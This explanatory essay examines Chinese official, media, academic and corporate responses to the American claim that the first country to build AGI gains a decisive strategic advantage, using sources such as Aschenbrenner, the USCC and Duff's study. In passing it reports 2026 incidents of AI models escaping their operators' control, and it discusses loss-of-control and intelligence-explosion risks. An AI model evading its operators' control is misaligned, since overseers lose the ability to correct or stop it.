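# Chinese responses to the claim that the first country to build AGI gains a decisive strategic advantage

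## The American argument that the first country to reach AGI wins

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people at nearly all cognitive tasks. Since 2024, a number of influential Americans have argued that the first country to build it will gain lasting dominance over all others. They include the Treasury secretary, a former OpenAI researcher and a commission that advises Congress, and they see China as America's rival. Some simply want the United States to race, while others want a state programme like the Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb during the Second World War. A few also want Washington to prepare to stop a rival's project. Chinese officials, Party media, scholars and AI companies have given differing responses.

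### The terms

People define AGI differently. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, defined it as AI that could do every remote job, according to *Summary of Situational Awareness*, a digest of his best-known essay. The Chinese term, 通用人工智能, is looser. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* notes that it translates more directly as "general-purpose artificial intelligence", which could describe any model with many uses.

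Superintelligence is AI far better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks. But according to the Reuters story *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), the Trump administration now prefers "superintelligence", or SI, as its name for the technology in general, so an official who mentions SI may mean only advanced AI.

In recursive self-improvement, AI does the research that produces better AI, which then does that research faster. This process might lead from AGI to superintelligence, and the very rapid rise in ability that could follow is called an intelligence explosion. Recursive self-improvement matters to the argument partly because it could widen the leader's advantage. If two countries' AI improves by the same steady percentage each month, a country that starts six months behind stays six months behind, and its AI stays weaker by the same factor. The leader pulls away only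 if the percentage rises as the AI gets better, and recursive self-improvement is the main reason to expect that it would.

The phrase "decisive strategic advantage" comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who defined it in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* as "a level of technological and other advantages" sufficient for its holder "to achieve complete world domination". Bostrom was thinking of an AI, or of the project that had built one, while the American argument applies the phrase to a state. This standard is very demanding. The EA Forum's reference entry *Decisive strategic advantage* adds that it depends on the opposition, since a weapon that could have conquered the world in the year 1000 might not suffice today. The entry also says that domination may be much harder than destruction, because the dominant party may also have to be safe from attack. From 1945 until the Soviet Union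 got the atomic bomb in 1949, only the United States had it. The United States could have done terrible damage to the Soviet Union but did not come to dominate it.

### The argument in six steps

Written out in full, the argument runs like this:

1. AGI is a threshold, and somebody can cross it soon.
2. A concentrated national effort will cross it first.
3. The country that crosses first can hold its lead, or widen it.
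4. The lead converts into economic and military dominance.
5. The winner controls what it has built.
6. A state must therefore race, or stop its rival from finishing.

Steps 3 and 4 make AGI different from other important inventions. Britain had steam power first and grew rich on it, but Germany and the United States caught up. If AGI spreads in the same way, the first country to build it will gain an advantage, perhaps a large one, but not a decisive one.

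If step 5 fails, however, half of the conclusion still holds. A government that expects to lose control of its own AGI has no good reason to race, but it still has reason to stop a rival, because the rival would lose control too. That would also be a reason for the two governments to stop each other by agreement.

The argument also needs all five premises to be true. Someone who gives each a 70% chance, assuming the earlier ones are true, should give all five together about a 17% chance. A defender of the argument can fairly reply that a one-in-six risk of permanent subordination is enough to act on. That reply is weaker if racing adds dangers, for example by leaving less time for safety work or by prompting a rival to start racing. Much of the dispute is therefore about these dangers, as well as the advantage the winner would gain.

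Chinese writers and officials have disputed nearly all of these steps, though seldom all at once, and some Chinese analysts accept several of them. Their responses need to be examined one step at a time.

### From an essay to cabinet speeches

Parts of the argument circulated in Washington before it became famous. Transformer reports that after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, members of the Biden administration grew concerned about AGI. Many in policy circles came to believe that AGI was near, that it would arrive suddenly, and that whoever built it first would gain lasting dominance. The administration had already restricted China's access to advanced chips in October 2022, and it came to see chips as the place to slow China down. In a 2024 essay, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, applied a version of the argument to a group of democracies, which would scale up AI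 quickly and keep key chips from their rivals. Authoritarian states could then share in the economic benefits if they became democracies, or face a superior military if they did not.

Aschenbrenner made the fullest version of the argument in *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page essay published in June 2024. He had worked on OpenAI's team for controlling systems smarter than people, and OpenAI fired him that April after he raised security concerns, according to a course page from Aalborg University. He extended trends in computing power, spending and algorithms, and expected AGI by about 2027. He expected vastly superhuman systems about a year later, once AGI had taken over AI research. He thought no start-up could handle superintelligence, so he predicted some form of government AGI project by 2027 or 2028.

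He supported the military step with the Gulf War of 1991, in which an American-led coalition with better sensors and guided weapons routed a large Iraqi army with few losses of its own. He argued that superintelligence would open such gaps much faster. AI Law Wiki's *Situational Awareness* summarises him as envisaging a century of discoveries in a decade and holding that a lead of mere months could bring an overwhelming advantage. Those two figures do not quite fit together. At ten times the normal pace of discovery, a six-month lead equals about five years of ordinary progress. That is a serious military gap, but it is hard to believe that it would by itself let one nuclear power dominate another. For months to be decisive, the speed-up must be much greater than tenfold, or the lead must widen over time, so the argument again depends on the intelligence explosion.

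Aschenbrenner was more careful about the remaining steps than many who took up his conclusion. He did not think the American lead was safe. China was not "at all out of the game yet", he wrote in the chapter *The Free World Must Prevail*, and he accused American laboratories of all but handing their key secrets to the Chinese Communist Party. *Situational Awareness*, a page of notes on the essay, collects abstracts that include his view that nobody yet knows how to control AI much smarter than people, that the problem is solvable, and that failure during a rapid intelligence explosion "could easily be catastrophic". He saw the lead as part of the solution, and one of his headings calls a healthy lead "decisive for safety". A country well ahead can slow down at the dangerous moment, but a country only just ahead would not have the time, so step 5 depends on step 3.

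*Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, a later check of the predictions he attached dates to, rates him as more convincing on computing and energy than on politics. It notes that commercial deals and looser export controls have departed from the security response he expected. He has also profited from the thesis through an investment fund he started soon after the essay appeared, which now manages more than $1.5 billion.

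Five months after the essay, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC) formally recommended that Congress "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program" aimed at "racing to and acquiring an Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) capability". The recommendation appears in *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies*, a chapter of the USCC's 2024 annual report. Under the proposal, Congress would give the executive branch the authority and money for multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies. The secretary of defense would give items in the AI supply chain a "DX Rating", the highest priority in American defence procurement, which obliges suppliers to fill those orders before others.

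The chapter offers little support for these claims. The commissioners say that a country with a lead in key technologies, especially those with first-mover advantages, will tip the balance of power in its favour and profit far into the century. But they are describing emerging technologies as a group, including quantum computing, biotechnology and batteries, and their summary doesn't explain why the first country to reach AGI in particular should gain such an advantage. On AI, they report that the United States leads in models and total computing power, and that China is having "mixed success".

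Obsolete's *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race*, a critical article published the same day as the Commission's report, found only a handful of mentions of AGI in the full 793 pages, all in the passages recommending the race. Jacob Helberg, a commissioner who later became an under secretary of state, had told Reuters that "China is racing towards AGI". The article found nothing in the report to support him, but allowed that he might still be right. It also noted that the Commission defines AGI inconsistently, first as "as good as or better than human capabilities" and then as something that "would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task". These are different goals, and anyone funding a programme to reach AGI would need to know which one it was for.

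Michael Kuiken, the commissioner who put the idea to his colleagues, told Axios in early 2025 that the United States should assume China might surprise it at any time, and should not wait for the intelligence agencies to report that China was further ahead than anyone had thought. This is an argument from precaution, so it does not need evidence of a Chinese race. It would hold just as well if China were doing nothing, and a Chinese planner could make the same argument about the United States. When Axios asked about the danger of losing control, Kuiken conceded that there were risks to confront along the way, but said he would "rather have the United States government with this capability" than the Chinese government. That explains who he thinks should own AGI but does not address whether any owner could control it.

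Two months after the Commission, the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank founded by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, wrote a memo for the incoming president. The memo, *Artificial General Intelligence (AGI)*, changes the second step. It argues that AGI "is not a pure hardware game", so the government can afford several "moonshot" programmes at once instead of betting on one. It proposes a computing cluster on a military base near Washington, with a general in charge, and a steering committee like the one that got American scientists working on radar and the atomic bomb in 1940.

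The memo also addresses the second half of step 6. It asks the National Security Council to prepare options to "destroy, disrupt, or delay" AGI systems, but only those that a rival has "weaponized against the United States". Other Americans soon went further and based a theory of deterrence on the threat of sabotage. The memo closes by describing the prize as "dominance for the next century". Yet it also compares AGI with electrification and digitisation, technologies that made their pioneers rich and then spread to everyone else, and it describes AGI as arriving in levels, with the next expected in 2025. If AGI arrives gradually and spreads as electricity did, it is hard to see how the first country to build it would stay dominant for a century.

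By 2026 a much shorter version of the argument had reached the cabinet. Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, is one of the officials in charge of American AI policy and leads on economic relations with China. His statements over the year do not add up to a single doctrine. Curtis's *Bessent calls Anthropic's Mythos a breakthrough in China AI race* reports that in April he called Mythos, an Anthropic model good at finding software flaws, a revolutionary step that would keep America ahead. The same article reports that he put the American lead at three to six months. At the end of May he said China was "trailing substantially", according to IANS's *China trails US in AI race, says Bessent*.

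Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's best-known line came on 23 June at the Economic Club of New York: "The biggest risk to AI is China getting ahead of us." Seth (2026), in *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*, reported that he ranked this above worries about safety or jobs. The sentence does not appear in the prepared text that the Treasury published, *Remarks from Secretary of the Treasury Scott Bessent at The Economic Club*. That text lists AI alongside shipbuilding and pharmaceuticals as a source of national power in which America must lead. Bessent seems to have added the stronger claim himself when he spoke. He went further in September, at an event hosted by the news site Breitbart. According to *Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win The AI Race* (2026), he said that if China were to pull away on AI, "then nothing else would matter" and there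 would be "no day after tomorrow".

That is step 4 in its most absolute form, but Bessent did not explain how a lead in AI would make everything else irrelevant. He mostly spoke of AI in general rather than AGI, though he told Congress a week later that Mythos was a step toward AGI. *Bessent says US needs more open-source AI models to compete with China* (Revell, 2026) reports that he said in the same testimony that Chinese firms distil American models, meaning that they train their own models on the outputs of American ones. If so, the leader's models are helping its pursuer, which counts against step 3.

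Bessent has also used the American lead to explain diplomacy with China. He said in June that China was willing to discuss AI "because we are ahead", and he had told CNBC in May that he doubted there would be any talks if China were leading, according to The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*. Treating the lead as a bargaining position is much more modest than expecting it to bring world domination. It also fits better with what the administration has done, since a government that fully believed the six steps would have little reason to share its testing practices with China. In November Bessent announced that a meeting between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping in Shenzhen would advance a dialogue on superintelligence, with a direct channel for warning each other of serious incidents. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) recounts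 that Trump said after the meeting that the two men had agreed on "joint guardrails".

The blunt version of the argument is popular in Congress. Senator Jim Banks, a Republican from Indiana, said in March 2026 that if the Chinese won the AI race, "they'll seize the moment and dominate us". His office reposted the remarks as *Exclusive* (2026). In June, Brian Mast, chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, described America as the "superhero" of the contest and China as the "supervillain", according to *US is 'superhero', China 'supervillain' in global AI contest, American officials warn* (2026), which Banks's office also reposted.

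### Americans who reject it

Many Americans do not accept the argument, and some of them have worked in the White House. Sriram Krishnan, an AI adviser to Trump, called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction, harmful and now effectively proven wrong", in remarks Transformer quoted in the spring of 2026. By September Bessent was telling Congress about steps toward AGI, so the administration has not been consistent on step 1. David Sacks, then Trump's chief adviser on AI, had a different idea of victory, in which "the world runs on the American technology stack". That contest has no end point, and selling chips abroad can count as winning.

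In a comment that Obsolete reprinted, the pseudonymous writer Gwern questioned steps 3 and 4. If the United States reached AGI a year or two before China, other countries would know that it was possible, know more and more about how to build it, and have every reason to hurry. The United States could try to wreck Chinese AI programmes by hacking or bombing them, license the technology to Beijing, or just enjoy rapid growth until rival systems arrived. Gwern argued that the advocates of racing had not chosen any of these options, and that no American government seems willing to take the ones that might preserve the lead. Gwern also anticipated the reply that an intelligence explosion would produce options nobody can now foresee, and called it unserious.

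Others think step 5 is the weak one. Senator Bernie Sanders called for an immediate pause on AI development in September 2026, after a series of incidents in which models escaped their operators' control. The following week Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade at above 10%, and wrote that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". Even some who want to win the race share this worry. *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, a Marine Corps University Press article, urges the "Free World" to reach AGI first but also warns of existential risks "that remain for any winner".

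The China specialists in Transformer's article object to the whole picture. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace thinks it gives American policymakers an increasingly unrealistic idea of what China wants from AI, and Samm Sacks of the think tank New America asks whose agendas the rivalry serves. The article traces how technology companies have used China to argue for military contracts and against regulation. This is a reason to doubt the companies' candour more than the argument itself, which could be true even if everyone who made it stood to profit.

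Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a co-author of the research behind the article, calls the race to a decisive strategic advantage a "dangerous fiction" that could bring about the contest it describes. Sacks saw a small example of this in Shanghai in the summer of 2025, just as the Trump administration released an AI plan whose first line puts the United States in a race for "global dominance". A Chinese participant at one meeting there said the line made life very hard for people in China arguing for safety guardrails.

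## Who answers in China, and what Chinese readers are told

The participant in Shanghai was one unnamed person at one meeting. Such a person can speak more frankly than any ministry, but the remark is not evidence of policy. Foreign readers often miss this kind of distinction. NOVAsia, a student journal, has criticised the American broadcaster CNBC, for example, for quoting Party tabloids ahead of Party officials.

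Rank matters because the Communist Party argues in private and publishes what it has settled. Wang (2025), in *Political Discourse, Debate, and Decisionmaking in the Chinese Communist Party*, a guide from the RAND Corporation, describes three channels: classified papers, an internal system in which officials and scholars may disagree, and a public one that the propaganda authorities police. Foreigners see almost only the third. A new policy usually appears there as a set phrase, called a *tifa*, which officials repeat word for word to show support. A phrase that appears in many outlets is therefore better evidence of a Party line than one striking article. Counting words in a single document is much less useful, and Wang criticises analysts who heavily emphasised that the word "security" appeared 91 times in the 2022 Party Congress report.

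### From Xi Jinping down to WeChat

The most authoritative texts are those the leadership has approved collectively, such as Party Congress reports, five-year plans and Central Committee communiqués. The drafters of a Congress report work through several thousand suggested changes over a year. The final text is settled policy, but it is general and unlikely to address a question as narrow as whether the first country to reach AGI gains a decisive advantage. Xi's speeches also bind officials, who must keep their regulations consistent with them.

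Foreign accounts of Xi's private conversations are weaker evidence. After the Shenzhen meeting in November 2026, Bessent said that Xi and Trump had agreed to keep people involved in military decisions. Beijing's published account is brief and adds little, as jacquesthibs points out.

Ministries speak for the government, but their statements are often more about diplomacy than the topic itself. In September 2026, just after a summit in the United States, a Foreign Ministry spokesperson said of the Trump administration's new name for AI that China "respects the U.S. formulation", according to ChinaTechNews' *Beijing Respects U.S. Move to Rebrand Artificial Intelligence as 'Super Intelligence'* (2026). CNA's *China says it 'respects' Trump's 'super intelligence' switch from AI* (2026) reported the same statement. The statement shows that Beijing did not want to quarrel over a word, but not that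 anyone there thinks superintelligence is near or would be decisive.

The Party's own publications, chiefly the theory journal *Qiushi* and the newspaper People's Daily, rank below the ministries. CSIS, an American think tank, describes People's Daily as the designated platform for transmitting the Party's official views. Editorials rank highest in the newspaper, followed by "commentator" articles, and both carry the Central Committee's approval.

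Foreign-policy commentaries often appear under the pen name Zhong Sheng, which sounds like "voice of China" or "voice of the centre". Michael Swaine classes them as "quasi-authoritative", according to The China Project's *Who speaks for the Chinese government?* (2017), while Wang calls them authoritative but often alarmist. They are also partly advocacy. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, found that Zhong Sheng articles on trade were meant to win over developing countries and isolate the United States.

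A signed article carries less weight, even in the same newspaper. In January 2026 People's Daily printed Peng and Zeng (2026), *为何全球关注超级人工智能*, a conversation about why the world was paying attention to superintelligence. Peng Fei is a staff commentator, and Zeng Yi is a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences who also heads an AI safety institute in Beijing. The editors evidently thought the subject suitable for their readers, but publishing Zeng's opinions did not make them the Party's position.

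Global Times, a nationalist tabloid, ranks much lower. According to NOVAsia, professors and retired generals write for it, but influential officials seldom do. It is a fair guide to the opinions the authorities tolerate, but not to what they themselves believe.

China Daily and Beijing Review are state publications that write in English, largely for foreigners. Last summer and autumn they ran opinion pieces, China Daily's *Beyond the AI race* (2026) and Beijing Review's *Beyond the AI 'race' metaphor* (2026), in which the writers hoped that the leading powers would learn to cooperate as well as compete. The writers may well be sincere, but such pieces mainly show how Beijing would like to look abroad, and even official translations of government documents sometimes differ from the Chinese in important ways. An English text is stronger evidence when a senior Chinese-language outlet takes the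 same position. For example, China Daily's editorial of 6 August, *Washington's acute AI paradox* (2026), accused Americans of distilling Chinese models while blaming China, and Zhong Sheng made the same complaint in People's Daily six weeks later.

State institutes' publications are harder to interpret. The China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR), which belongs to the Ministry of State Security, studies foreign countries for the leadership. Its scholars' public articles show which arguments are circulating near officials, but not which the officials believe. Much of the advice is never made public. Wang quotes a vice president of the Central Party School who in 2018 called internal publication the most important way for the school's experts to advise decision-makers. Researchers' ideas sometimes reach the top leadership. Air force theorists were writing about a "world-class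 air force" before Xi told the whole military in 2016 to become "world-class", and Wang thinks it very likely that the phrase began with them.

University centres, such as those at Tsinghua, Fudan and Tongji, are further from the state and have more contact with foreigners. Some of their scholars discuss the rivalry quite openly. Cai Cuihong, deputy director of Fudan's Center for Global AI Innovative Governance, told the news site Guancha that three American administrations had all assumed that China is their most important strategic competitor in AI. Experts can also have a semi-official role abroad. In February 2025 Chinese institutions launched a research network, the China AI Safety and Development Association. According to Carnegie Endowment (2025), it describes itself as China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes of Britain and the United States. Its members can tell foreigners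 a good deal about Chinese thinking on risk but cannot commit the government to anything.

Company executives speak for their companies. CSET's *China is starting to talk about AI superintelligence* (2025) reports that Alibaba publicly embraced AGI and superintelligence in 2025. This is evidence of Alibaba's ambitions, and perhaps of what it wanted investors and recruits to hear. *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* observes that Chinese companies work under pressure from the party-state but don't take all their direction from it.

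Technology media have the least authority of these sources but more readers than some. The WeChat accounts AI Era (新智元) and Synced (机器之心) each have millions of followers, and larger sites regularly republish their articles. Chinese engineers are most likely to encounter the American argument about AGI in these outlets.

### Duff's study of four Western essays

In May 2026, Calvin Duff, a British diplomat on sabbatical, published *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse*, which analysed 61 mainland Chinese sources that discussed four Western essays. All four essays predict superintelligence within a few years.

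| Essay | Main argument | Chinese articles | Estimated readership | Share mentioning US-China competition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Situational Awareness" (Leopold Aschenbrenner) | The United States should keep its dominance through an AI Manhattan Project | 13 | Hundreds of thousands | Not given separately |
| "Superintelligence Strategy" (Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt, Alexandr Wang) | States may deter one another from building superintelligence | 6 | Hundreds of thousands | Not given separately |
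| "AI 2027" (Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues) | A scenario of a US-China race to superintelligence | Over 20 | Over 1 million | 60% |
| "The Adolescence of Technology" (Dario Amodei) | The main risks of powerful AI and how to defend against them | Over 20 | Over 1 million | 18% |

Most of the articles had between 1,000 and 100,000 views, and only six had more. The liveliest discussions were on Zhihu, a question-and-answer site, where threads on "AI 2027" reached nearly 200,000 views and those on Amodei's essay nearly 280,000. These numbers are respectable for long essays about AI, though tiny for a country with over a billion internet users. "Situational Awareness", which makes the fullest case for a decisive American lead, did comparatively badly. Part of its coverage came about a year late, when Aschenbrenner's hedge fund returns put him back in the news, so some Chinese readers met his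 argument through an investment story.

Duff found that 85% of the sources were neutral, meaning that they took no position on the essay's content. He calls the overall pattern "serious, sympathetic engagement", and some examples support this. AI Era described Amodei, a prominent supporter of chip controls against China, as "gentle and elegant". One Zhihu user compared humanity to passengers discussing dinner in the back of a car whose front has already gone over a cliff. But neutral sources aren't necessarily sympathetic, since a website that depends on traffic can pass on a frightening forecast without believing it. Several Zhihu users also complained that "AI 2027" was biased against China, and others dismissed the scenario as half science fiction.

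### The missing passages about China

Competition between the United States and China is central to all four essays, but only 43% of the sources mentioned it, and most of those did so in passing. The gap between the two best-covered essays is wide, at 60% and 18%, but each had just over 20 articles, so those percentages represent about a dozen articles and about four.

Some writers made passages about China vaguer, and others cut them. One outlet, 硅星GenAI, wrote of AI being misused "for seizing power" where Amodei had written about the Chinese government in particular. A headhunting firm translated "CCP" as "large state entities". AI Era published a shortened "AI 2027" timeline that didn't mention China. Wall Street News (华尔街见闻), a Chinese financial site, translated nearly all of Amodei's essay, including his general discussion of authoritarian misuse, but left out the paragraph that singled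 out the CCP as a threat.

Duff thinks most of this was self-censorship. The originals are freely available in mainland China, and some Chinese writers directly discussed the passages about their country, which would be odd if the state had ordered everyone to drop them. He adds that editors may have judged that their readers cared more about new technology than geopolitics.

The first of these reasons is the weaker one. An English essay on a foreign website reaches far fewer people than a Chinese translation, so the authorities could easily ignore the essay and object to the translation. It is also hard to tell from the cuts whether officials ordered them or editors made them out of caution, because editors who know the limits do not need an instruction each time. In 2023 the state-run Global Times translated an American essay about Chinese scientists, and most of its changes removed or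 blunted criticism of China, according to ChinaFile's *The Global Times Translated My Op-Ed. Here’s What They Changed* (2023). Private technology accounts made much the same kind of cut.

The four essays stayed available, which does show that the authorities were not greatly alarmed by them. Officials can act quickly when something alarms them. After a clip of Xi talking about living to 150 spread abroad, they suppressed discussion of it on Chinese platforms. Carnegie Endowment (2026) recounts that one man's WeChat joke about immortality never reached the colleague he sent it to.

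Portraying the Party as the villain seems to be harder to publish in Chinese than discussing rivalry with the United States. In October 2026 Sina republished a policy essay, Mei (2026), *从“人工智能”到“超级智能”*, whose subtitle accuses the United States of turning AI into a project of national strategic competition. Fudan's Center for Global AI Innovative Governance has discussed, in English, an Anthropic report warning that Chinese laboratories could cut the American lead to a few months. It is therefore easier for Chinese readers to learn that Americans want to win than to learn why some Americans fear losing. When technology writers leave out the struggle for dominance, that is no evidence that they reject the idea of a decisive lead, because many may have thought the subject unwise to discuss.

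### Whether the state has a narrative of its own

Duff inferred from the free access, wide coverage and lack of systematic politicisation that there was "no coherent, state-led narrative around transformative AI in China at present". He saw this as an opening for Western ideas, which Chinese academics, journalists and company researchers might carry into policy. Matt Sheehan's work on Chinese regulation suggests that ideas can reach policy this way, but Duff did not test whether these essays had.

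Duff's sample is a good guide to what happens to Western essays in Chinese media but a poor guide to what the Party thinks, because it includes an official text only if that text discusses one of the four essays. The only state-affiliated coverage came from The Paper, a state media outlet that picked up two of the essays, and a state-backed think tank that discussed a third. The People's Daily conversation with Zeng Yi appeared four months before Duff published, but it falls outside the sample because it was not about any of the essays. Public silence is also hard to interpret. If Wang is right that leaders publish only after they have agreed, their silence in May could have meant that they had no view, were still arguing, or had decided and saw no reason to announce it.

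Official and state media said much more in the autumn. On 10 September Guangming Online, the website of a newspaper that the Party's propaganda department publishes, carried a Global Times report that Anthropic researchers feared AI could destroy humanity within the decade. *US, PRC Press on AI Doomsday Warnings* (Cowhig, 2026) includes a translation of the report. Chinese policymakers were already preparing for some of the same risks, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026).

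The Zhong Sheng commentary appeared six days later. It argued that AI did not belong to the strongest countries alone, and that governments should not treat it as a contest in which one side's gain is the other's loss. AsiaOne's *AI is not a 'monopoly of great powers', China's top newspaper says* (2026) reports that the commentary accused Washington of using the fight against distillation as cover for seeking a monopoly, and offered "constructive and professional" talks.

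Taken with the English-language pieces from August and September, this does look like a state-led narrative, but it is about American conduct. It leaves open whether AGI is close and whether the first country to build it would dominate the rest. A government might oppose a monopoly because it thinks the technology will spread anyway, or equally because it thinks the winner will gain enormously and expects to lose.

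*Qiushi* came closer to the subject in November, when it published an article warning that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. According to jacquesthibs, Sheehan calls it the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet, though some readers may take it as the journal's own view. Duff described a discussion that the state had mostly left to technology writers, and the article makes that description out of date. By Wang's test, though, a single article is not yet a Party line. The evidence would be stronger if officials repeated the article's wording or the leadership used it in a document of its own.

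## Whether Beijing and Chinese labs are aiming for AGI

Chinese authorities have repeated the term 通用人工智能 much more often than the warning in *Qiushi*. The Politburo, ministries and provinces have used it, and it appears in the latest five-year plan. Anyone who believes that China is pursuing the same threshold as the United States can cite these documents, but officials rarely explain whether they mean AGI or, more loosely, general-purpose AI.

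Even a clear statement that China wanted AGI would not show that it expected AGI soon or thought the first country to build it would dominate the rest. A government can want AGI without expecting it soon, just as many governments have wanted fusion power for decades. It can also expect AGI soon and still doubt that building it first would bring dominance. A government that wanted AGI and held both beliefs would have a strong reason to race, but most of the Chinese evidence concerns only whether China wants AGI.

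### A term with two meanings

The State Council's 2017 national AI plan included research on "data-driven general artificial intelligence mathematical models and theory". *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy* (Johnson 2025), an article for the Jamestown Foundation, an American think tank, treats this as the start of official interest in AGI. The Chinese phrase contains 通用人工智能, the term for AGI, but 通用 ("general") can just as well describe the mathematical models, in which case the drafters wanted general models for AI rather than models of general AI. Johnson later writes that policy in 2017 and 2018 stopped short of using the term. Zilan Qian, in the essay *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement* (2026), thinks readers could safely take the 2017 usage to mean general-purpose AI.

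In April 2023 the Politburo, the Party's two dozen or so most senior leaders, called for the development of 通用人工智能. The top leadership had never used the term before, according to ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and politics. In early 2025 ChinaTalk published an imaginary debate between a Believer, who thinks China is racing to AGI, and a Skeptic. The Believer argues that everyone was talking about AGI in the months after ChatGPT appeared, so the leaders must have discussed human-level AI. The Skeptic cites a People's Daily article published a couple of months after the meeting to explain the Politburo's wording. The article contrasted specialised AI with general-purpose AI, which can do many different tasks, and described the latter as being in its early stages. ChatGPT already fitted that description. The Party uses People's Daily to pass on its views, so the article is good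 evidence that the leaders meant something less than AGI.

Gao Wen's article in the same newspaper in February 2025 is stronger evidence that Beijing is aiming for AGI. Gao heads Pengcheng Laboratory, a state research centre, and once briefed Xi on AI. He wrote of a "transitional phase from weak AI to strong AI" and called AI a "strategic commanding height in great power competition". "Strong AI" normally means AI with something like human intelligence, so Gao meant more than a chatbot with many uses. But he was writing under his own name, so the article may not reflect official policy, and the transition he described could take decades.

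Other texts that Johnson cites almost certainly don't refer to AGI. In June 2025 the industry ministry told officials to plan for both 通用大模型 ("general-purpose large models") and models for particular industries. The contrast with industry models shows that 通用 means "general-purpose" here. Johnson also argues that AI Plus, the August 2025 policy for spreading AI through the economy, made AGI a national goal. The passages he quotes from it are about scientific models, AI agents and companies built around AI, and none contains the term 通用人工智能 ("artificial general intelligence"). Johnson himself calls these capabilities "AGI-adjacent".

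The best evidence for the stronger meaning is the five-year plan of March 2026. It calls on the country to "explore pathways toward the development of Artificial General Intelligence", in Qian's translation, and its next sentence deals separately with 通用大模型 (general-purpose large models). If the drafters had only wanted versatile models, they could have used that second term alone. Qian concludes that nobody can now safely assume the weaker meaning. That seems right, but the plan still need not mean AI that equals people at nearly everything. The same passage mentions robots and groups of cooperating agents, and such AI could be far more general than a language model while remaining well below human level. The wording was also not wholly new, since the city of Beijing had promised in 2023 to explore "new paths" to 通用人工智能. The plan's executive summary does not use the term.

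Translators have not settled the question either. In a Chinese text published by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the translator rendered the Chinese term as "general purpose AI". According to CSET's note, Chinese writers who use the term usually mean broadly capable AI, not AI that resembles human thought. But CSET's analysts of Chinese state projects generally write "AGI". An English reader could therefore get opposite impressions of China's aims from two CSET publications.

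### Is there a state effort to build AGI?

Johnson's evidence from institutions is more persuasive than the evidence from vocabulary. In 2020 the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence opened with support from the city and two national ministries. It aims to build "general intelligent agents" with the core cognitive abilities of people, which is AGI by most definitions. In 2023 the city promised to pool computing power, create open training data and fund research on large models. Anhui province adopted a three-year plan for general AI, and in 2025 Shanghai named robots and brain-inspired computing among the branches of general AI. Johnson concludes that the Party is pursuing both AGI and the spread of AI as parts of one strategy.

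ChinaTalk's Skeptic replies that the details of the local policies are mostly about health care, government services, city management and self-driving cars. Some of Johnson's examples fit this description. The event he cites in Inner Mongolia was a competition for applications of general AI, which drew more than 120 companies. Johnson also argues that a 2018 speech by Xi "presupposed AGI ambitions even if the term itself was not used". But if officials reveal an ambition for AGI whether or not they use the term, no speech could count as evidence against the theory.

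*China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence*, a September 2025 op-ed in The Wire China, argues the opposite. Its writers are Kristy Loke, an independent researcher on Chinese AI, and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who calls the race a dangerous fiction. They write that most of China's influential policy advisers doubt that AGI is imminent and consider today's methods a promising step towards it but probably not enough. China's leaders have not made AGI a national target, and the writers found no sign of a major investment in a Manhattan-type project. They do see a real race to AGI, but between American companies that use China as a justification. However, the op-ed doesn't name the advisers, and it was published six months before the five-year plan.

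Spending is a better test than wording, because a state that thought AGI was close and decisive would presumably pay for it. ChinaTalk's Skeptic has a strong case on this test. After the 2023 Politburo meeting, the industry ministry included 通用人工智能 in a funding round, alongside the metaverse and brain-computer interfaces. The projects aimed for data centres with just 1,024 graphics chips, when American companies were building clusters of 100,000. In January 2025 the Bank of China announced a trillion yuan ($140 billion) over five years for AI, but the money was also meant for robotics, new materials and biomanufacturing. The Believer blames American export controls for the small clusters. The Skeptic answers that China added over a million AI chips in 2024 but scattered them among many sites, often leaving them underused, and that nobody who expected AGI soon would do that.

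ChinaTalk judged that the Skeptic had the stronger case but cautioned that things could change, and some have. In September 2026 Zhipu, the AI company known abroad as Z.ai, was running its service on more than 100,000 Chinese-made chips, according to AI普瑞斯's *唐杰发文：智谱实现了RSI的最小循环* (2026). Those chips answer users' requests, which is easier to organise than training one huge model, but they show that Chinese companies can now assemble clusters of that size. The state has also invested in a company that openly pursues AGI. 林 (2026), in *梁文锋与投资人4小时闭门会内容流出 AGI才是目标 不急着现在抢芝麻*, reports that the national AI industry fund joined DeepSeek's first outside funding round in June, which raised more than 50 billion yuan (about $7 billion). Tencent, JD.com and NetEase also invested, and the founder, Liang Wenfeng, put in about 20 billion yuan. This looks more like a private venture with the state among its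 shareholders than a Manhattan Project.

CSET's analysts argue that China is both applying AI and pursuing AGI, in response to Americans who had praised it for applying AI instead of chasing AGI. They say China is funding several routes to AGI at once: large language models, AI that copies features of the brain, and "embodied" AI, which learns by acting in the physical world. One reason is Chinese doubt about language models. CSET's *Chinese Critiques of Large Language Models* warns that Western companies may be badly placed to switch if language models fall short.

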